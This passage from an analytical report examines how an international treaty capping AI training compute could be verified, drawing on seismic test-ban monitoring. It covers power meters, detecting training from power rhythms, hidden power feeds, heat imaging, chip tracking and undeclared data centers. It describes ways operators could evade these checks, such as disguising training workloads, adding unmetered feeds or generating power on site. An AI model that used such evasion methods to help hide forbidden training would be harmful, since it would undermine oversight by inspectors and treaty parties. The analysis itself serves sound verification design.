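That figure is an upper bound, and it is possible that no real schedule of work reaches it. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41 per cent. If the inspectors can impose further checks, such as re-running the declared work under the conditions they observed, the upper bound falls to 5.9 per cent.

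At their rated speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If every hidden operation were useful for training, 41 per cent of that total would be enough for four forbidden runs of 10²⁵ operations each, but 5.9 per cent would be too little for one. The meter is therefore useful for enforcing such a limit only with the extra checks. The measurements came from single chips in a laboratory, using the chip's own energy counter, so a whole data center might give different figures.

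A data center's power record reveals more about the kind of work its chips are doing than about the amount. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of recordings that contained no such run.

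They then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding the training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well with this disguise.

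So the operator controls what reaches the meter, but may have to give something up to use that control. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a field test, because the power records were simulated and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Both papers also assume that the meter measures all the power.

### Ten megawatts the meter never sees

Suppose a certified meter on a site's main supply correctly measures 50 MW and signs the reading, but a second feed supplies another 10 MW to a hall that the meter does not cover. The meter still passes every check. Its signature and certificate are valid, its enclosure is intact, and it responds properly to a test load.

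*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. By the earlier calculation, that many chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days.

To expose the second feed, inspectors need an outside measurement that covers both. If both feeds come from the grid, the electricity company's own meters should show a total of 60 MW. Suppose those meters can be wrong by a fraction e in either direction. An honest site could then appear to use as much as 50(1 + e), and the cheating site as little as 60(1 − e). Inspectors can always tell the two apart only if:

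50(1 + e) < 60(1 − e), so e < 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent

With an error of 9.1 per cent, either site could appear to use about 54.5 MW. A hidden feed of 1 MW would be much harder to find, because the error would have to stay below 1 per cent.

The comparison also requires the two sets of meters to cover the same equipment. If the certified meters measure only the racks, the electricity company's figure will also include cooling and lighting. Suppose these add 10 to 30 per cent, and the inspectors do not know the exact figure. An honest site with 50 MW in its racks would draw 55 to 65 MW from the grid, and the cheating site would draw 66 to 78 MW. The permissible error falls from 9.1 per cent to less than 0.8 per cent. A certified meter on the cooling plant would remove most of this uncertainty.

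If the host is a private company, the electricity company is an outsider with its own reasons to measure correctly, but a state host may own the electricity company or be able to give it orders. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this kind of monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues mention getting around a reluctant government by stealing its grid data or using devices that measure activity on the grid. They also point out that a state could put a data center inside a power plant. The grid meters would then miss the 10 MW.

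**Heat images.** Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, whatever the electricity's source, so a satellite or aircraft might measure the heat instead. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, describe how to do this for a cooling tower. An analyst estimates the temperature of the exhaust air from a thermal image, then uses a model of the tower to calculate how much heat the tower releases. The analyst also has to know or estimate the weather and the flow of cooling water.

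By a rough calculation, an error of one degree in either direction in the exhaust temperature could conceal a hidden feed of 10 MW. Suppose air enters the tower at 20 °C and 50 per cent humidity and leaves saturated with water vapour. If the fans move enough air for 60 MW to produce an exhaust temperature of 30 °C, 50 MW would produce about 28 °C, a difference of only two degrees.

*Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) reports corrections of about 1 to 9 degrees to temperatures taken from such images. Someone relying on an uncorrected image could therefore miss the second feed or infer one that did not exist. Averaging many images would reduce random errors, but not a consistent mistake about the air flow. The operator could also change the fan speed. Aleman and Garrett say that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for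 long periods with the fans off, which requires a separate calculation.

**Chip records.** Inspectors could also compare the number of chips on site with the number that suppliers delivered. Here they would be looking for 60,000 chips where the host had declared 50,000. Existing records are not detailed enough for this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, 100 times as many as the hidden hall contains.

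The table compares these outside checks. The error limits are calculations from the example, not published figures for real instruments.

| Outside check | Honest site | Site with the second feed | Error must be below | How the host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meters, covering the same equipment as the certified meter | 50 MW | 60 MW | 9.1% | Generate power on site, or control the electricity company |
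| Grid meters, with cooling uncertain | 55–65 MW | 66–78 MW | 0.8% | As above |
| Heat image of the cooling towers | 28 °C exhaust | 30 °C exhaust | 1 °C | Change the fan speed, or release heat elsewhere |
| Delivery records for the site | 50,000 chips | 60,000 chips | 9.1% | Buy chips through another company |

None of these checks matches what neighbouring seismic stations provide. The checks could show that the site used an extra 10 MW, but not that the power went to chips, let alone to training. As in the Lop Nor dispute, two governments could agree on the measurement and disagree about what caused it.

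Inspectors could also look for the cable. Baker and colleagues propose copying *design information verification*, in which nuclear inspectors compare a facility with its declared design, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. At a new data center, inspectors could trace the power cables before builders closed the walls. This would be harder at an existing site, and somebody could add a cable later.

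### How long a site may stay silent

Because training takes so long, a short gap in the data matters less at a data center than at a seismic station. At a site with 10,000 chips, the IMS requirement of 98 per cent availability would allow 7.3 days a year without data, during which the chips could provide 1.75 million chip-hours, about a quarter of what a forbidden run needs. If the site only matched the 2024 average for certified primary seismic stations, it would go 44 days a year without data, long enough for a complete run.

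A percentage is a poor limit for larger sites. With 100,000 chips, a forbidden run takes less than three days, so even 98 per cent availability would leave enough unmeasured time for two runs. An agreement could instead limit the chip-hours that a host may leave unmeasured across all its sites.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens when a host exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a host that refuses to cooperate with verification. Other states could presume that it was hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The second option would avoid an argument about motives. In 2019 Russia could describe sending its radionuclide data as voluntary, but a host could not make that claim under such a rule.

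The consequence of a gap in the data could grow with the gap's length, because treating every gap as a breach would punish honest operators for broken meters. For example, if a rack's meter failed, the operator would have to switch off the rack if it could not replace the meter within a day. Switching off one rack in a hall of 320 would reduce computing capacity by 0.3 per cent. A meter on each row could confirm that the rack was off, because the row's total should match the sum of the remaining rack meters.

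In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the operator powers off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and the inspectors continuously check that it stays off. The secretariat in Vienna has no comparable sanction, because switching off a seismometer would only harm the network. An AI company loses income when its chips stand idle, so the threat of a shutdown would give it a reason to keep the meters working.

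A power to order shutdowns could be abused, particularly if a rival government influences the inspectors. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If shutdowns followed a fixed rule and needed this shared approval, an operator that stopped sending data could face worse consequences than a host in the IMS does.

### Trade secrets

Unlike a seismic record, a detailed power record from a data center may be worth a lot to a competitor. From the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues use to detect training, a rival could probably work out when a company started a large run, how quickly it was going and how often it stopped. (This is an inference from their method, as their aim was only to detect training.)

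The ten-second averages in the design above would protect the company's secret, but they would also hide the rhythm that the inspectors need as evidence. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ten-second averages would still be adequate for comparing a site's total power with the grid meters.

That design therefore keeps the detailed readings under seal on site, for analysis on a computer in the building that both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest measures like those for the sensors, such as disclosing the design and scanning the hardware, though they expect both to be harder for a computer that analyses data. They also describe an off-site alternative, in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the host controls their outside connections and checks what people carry out of the room. In either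 case, if the computer gave only one "yes" or "no" a day, the inspectors would receive 365 bits a year, or 46 bytes.

Sealing the data would remove the independent check that NDCs provide in the IMS, because an outside institute would have to trust the people who ran the program. Several states could restore some of that check by examining the program beforehand and sending observers to watch it run.

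Publishing the program would also help a dishonest operator design a disguise that the program could not detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some parts for scrutiny and keep others confidential. But any confidential test would again require some states to trust others. The premise of equal access therefore fails, and sealed data only partly make up for the lack of access.

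### Keeping up with the machines

The secretariat in Vienna can understand a seismic station completely, and the station changes slowly. A power meter is no more complicated, so an AI secretariat could certify one in much the same way, but the equipment whose power it measures is harder to understand.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a new generation of AI chips appears every 12 to 18 months. Each generation would need new measurements of energy per operation, because the figures for the A100 would not apply to it. The host could supply sample chips to the AI secretariat's laboratory before installing the rest. A company that designs its own chips might object, since the samples could reveal its plans.

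Data centers also need repairs much more often than seismic stations. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,240 chips would have about five a day. Not all of them would require a technician, but many common repairs involve unplugging, cleaning or replacing parts by hand.

A sealed enclosure around each rack would be impractical because technicians would keep breaking the seals. A sealed meter on the rack's supply cable would let them work on the chips without touching the meter. Taps on the connections between individual chips are more of a problem. Baker and colleagues think the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

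The limits in the agreement may change too, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the parties lowered the limit on training runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in under three days. Errors and gaps that were acceptable under the old limit would be too large. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to be most suitable while states can tolerate a fairly large margin of error, which probably means the early years of an agreement.

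### Sites nobody has declared

The IMS can record an explosion at a site that no state has declared, but a meter in a data center measures only the equipment connected to it. Even perfect sensors at every declared data center would reveal nothing about a secret one.

Satellites can find some undeclared sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four of the smaller ones. They explain the difference by what is visible from above:

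- A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building of that size.
- A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

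Teague and colleagues examined the extreme case of a data center on the seabed. They found that a thermal camera would probably not detect it outside shallow, calm water. Building it would be more conspicuous, because the work takes skills similar to those needed to design and build full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and because there are only about 60 cable-laying ships in the world. Frequent repairs would also be very difficult. They concluded that a state would be more likely to put a secret data center underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial site.

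Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the need to find buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the American government's Blue Lantern programme, which checks exports of military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They also note that a state could avoid such checks by using older chips or making its own.

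The agreement would still need inspections of suspected sites. A seismic signal gives inspectors a place to start, but a secret data center produces no comparable signal. The lead would have to come from satellite images, chip records, intelligence or a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections would struggle to find well-hidden sites, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart write that a site with 5,000 chips, for instance, could contribute to such a run. Two of these sites would equal the hidden hall in the example, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

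Large projects involve many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could keep a secret project smaller, and AI systems may take over some of the work.

This premise is the hardest of the seven to restore. Its failure matters regardless of who operates the sensors at declared sites, because a resident inspector in one data center cannot see another that the host has kept secret.

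### Operators, inspectors or both

The IMS relies on host operation, but an AI agreement could give the sensors to inspectors or have both sides run them together. Under joint operation, both sides would have to be present whenever anyone opened, moved or replaced a sensor. The ratings in the table are inferences. "Shutdown" means the sensors stop supplying data.

| | Operator-run | Inspector-run | Jointly run |
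|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest: existing staff do the work | Highest if inspectors are always present | High: every repair needs both sides |
| Intrusion | Low between inspections | High: outsiders work near secret equipment | Medium: outsiders enter for agreed tasks |
| Exposure to false inputs | High: the operator controls the sensors and the wiring | Medium: the operator still controls the wiring and programs | Medium: neither side can alter a sensor alone |
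| Exposure to shutdown | High: the operator can switch the sensors off | Medium: the operator can cut the power or refuse entry | Medium: either side can delay a repair |

Published work supports some of the reasoning behind these ratings. Baker and colleagues note that the host's staff constantly escort nuclear inspectors, which limits what the inspectors can see but adds to the cost. They also think hosts may trust inspectors from a third party more easily than inspectors from a rival state.

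Permanent inspectors would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one inspector on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, not all of them used for AI. Keeping one inspector on duty at each would require roughly 1,400 to 5,600 people.

Inspectors would gain less from running the meters themselves than they might expect. In the example, the second feed bypasses the certified meter whether the data center's operator or an inspector runs it. A resident inspector might notice the extra hall, but only if free to move around the site. The energy needed for a given amount of computing would also still vary, whoever ran the meters.

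A mixed arrangement would put the inspectors where they are most useful. The operator could maintain the hundreds of rack meters, where repairs are frequent and a single false reading has little effect. Inspectors could run the few meters where power enters the site and hold the seals on the switchgear. To hide 10 MW, the operator would then have to bring in power through a cable the inspectors had not found or generate it on site.
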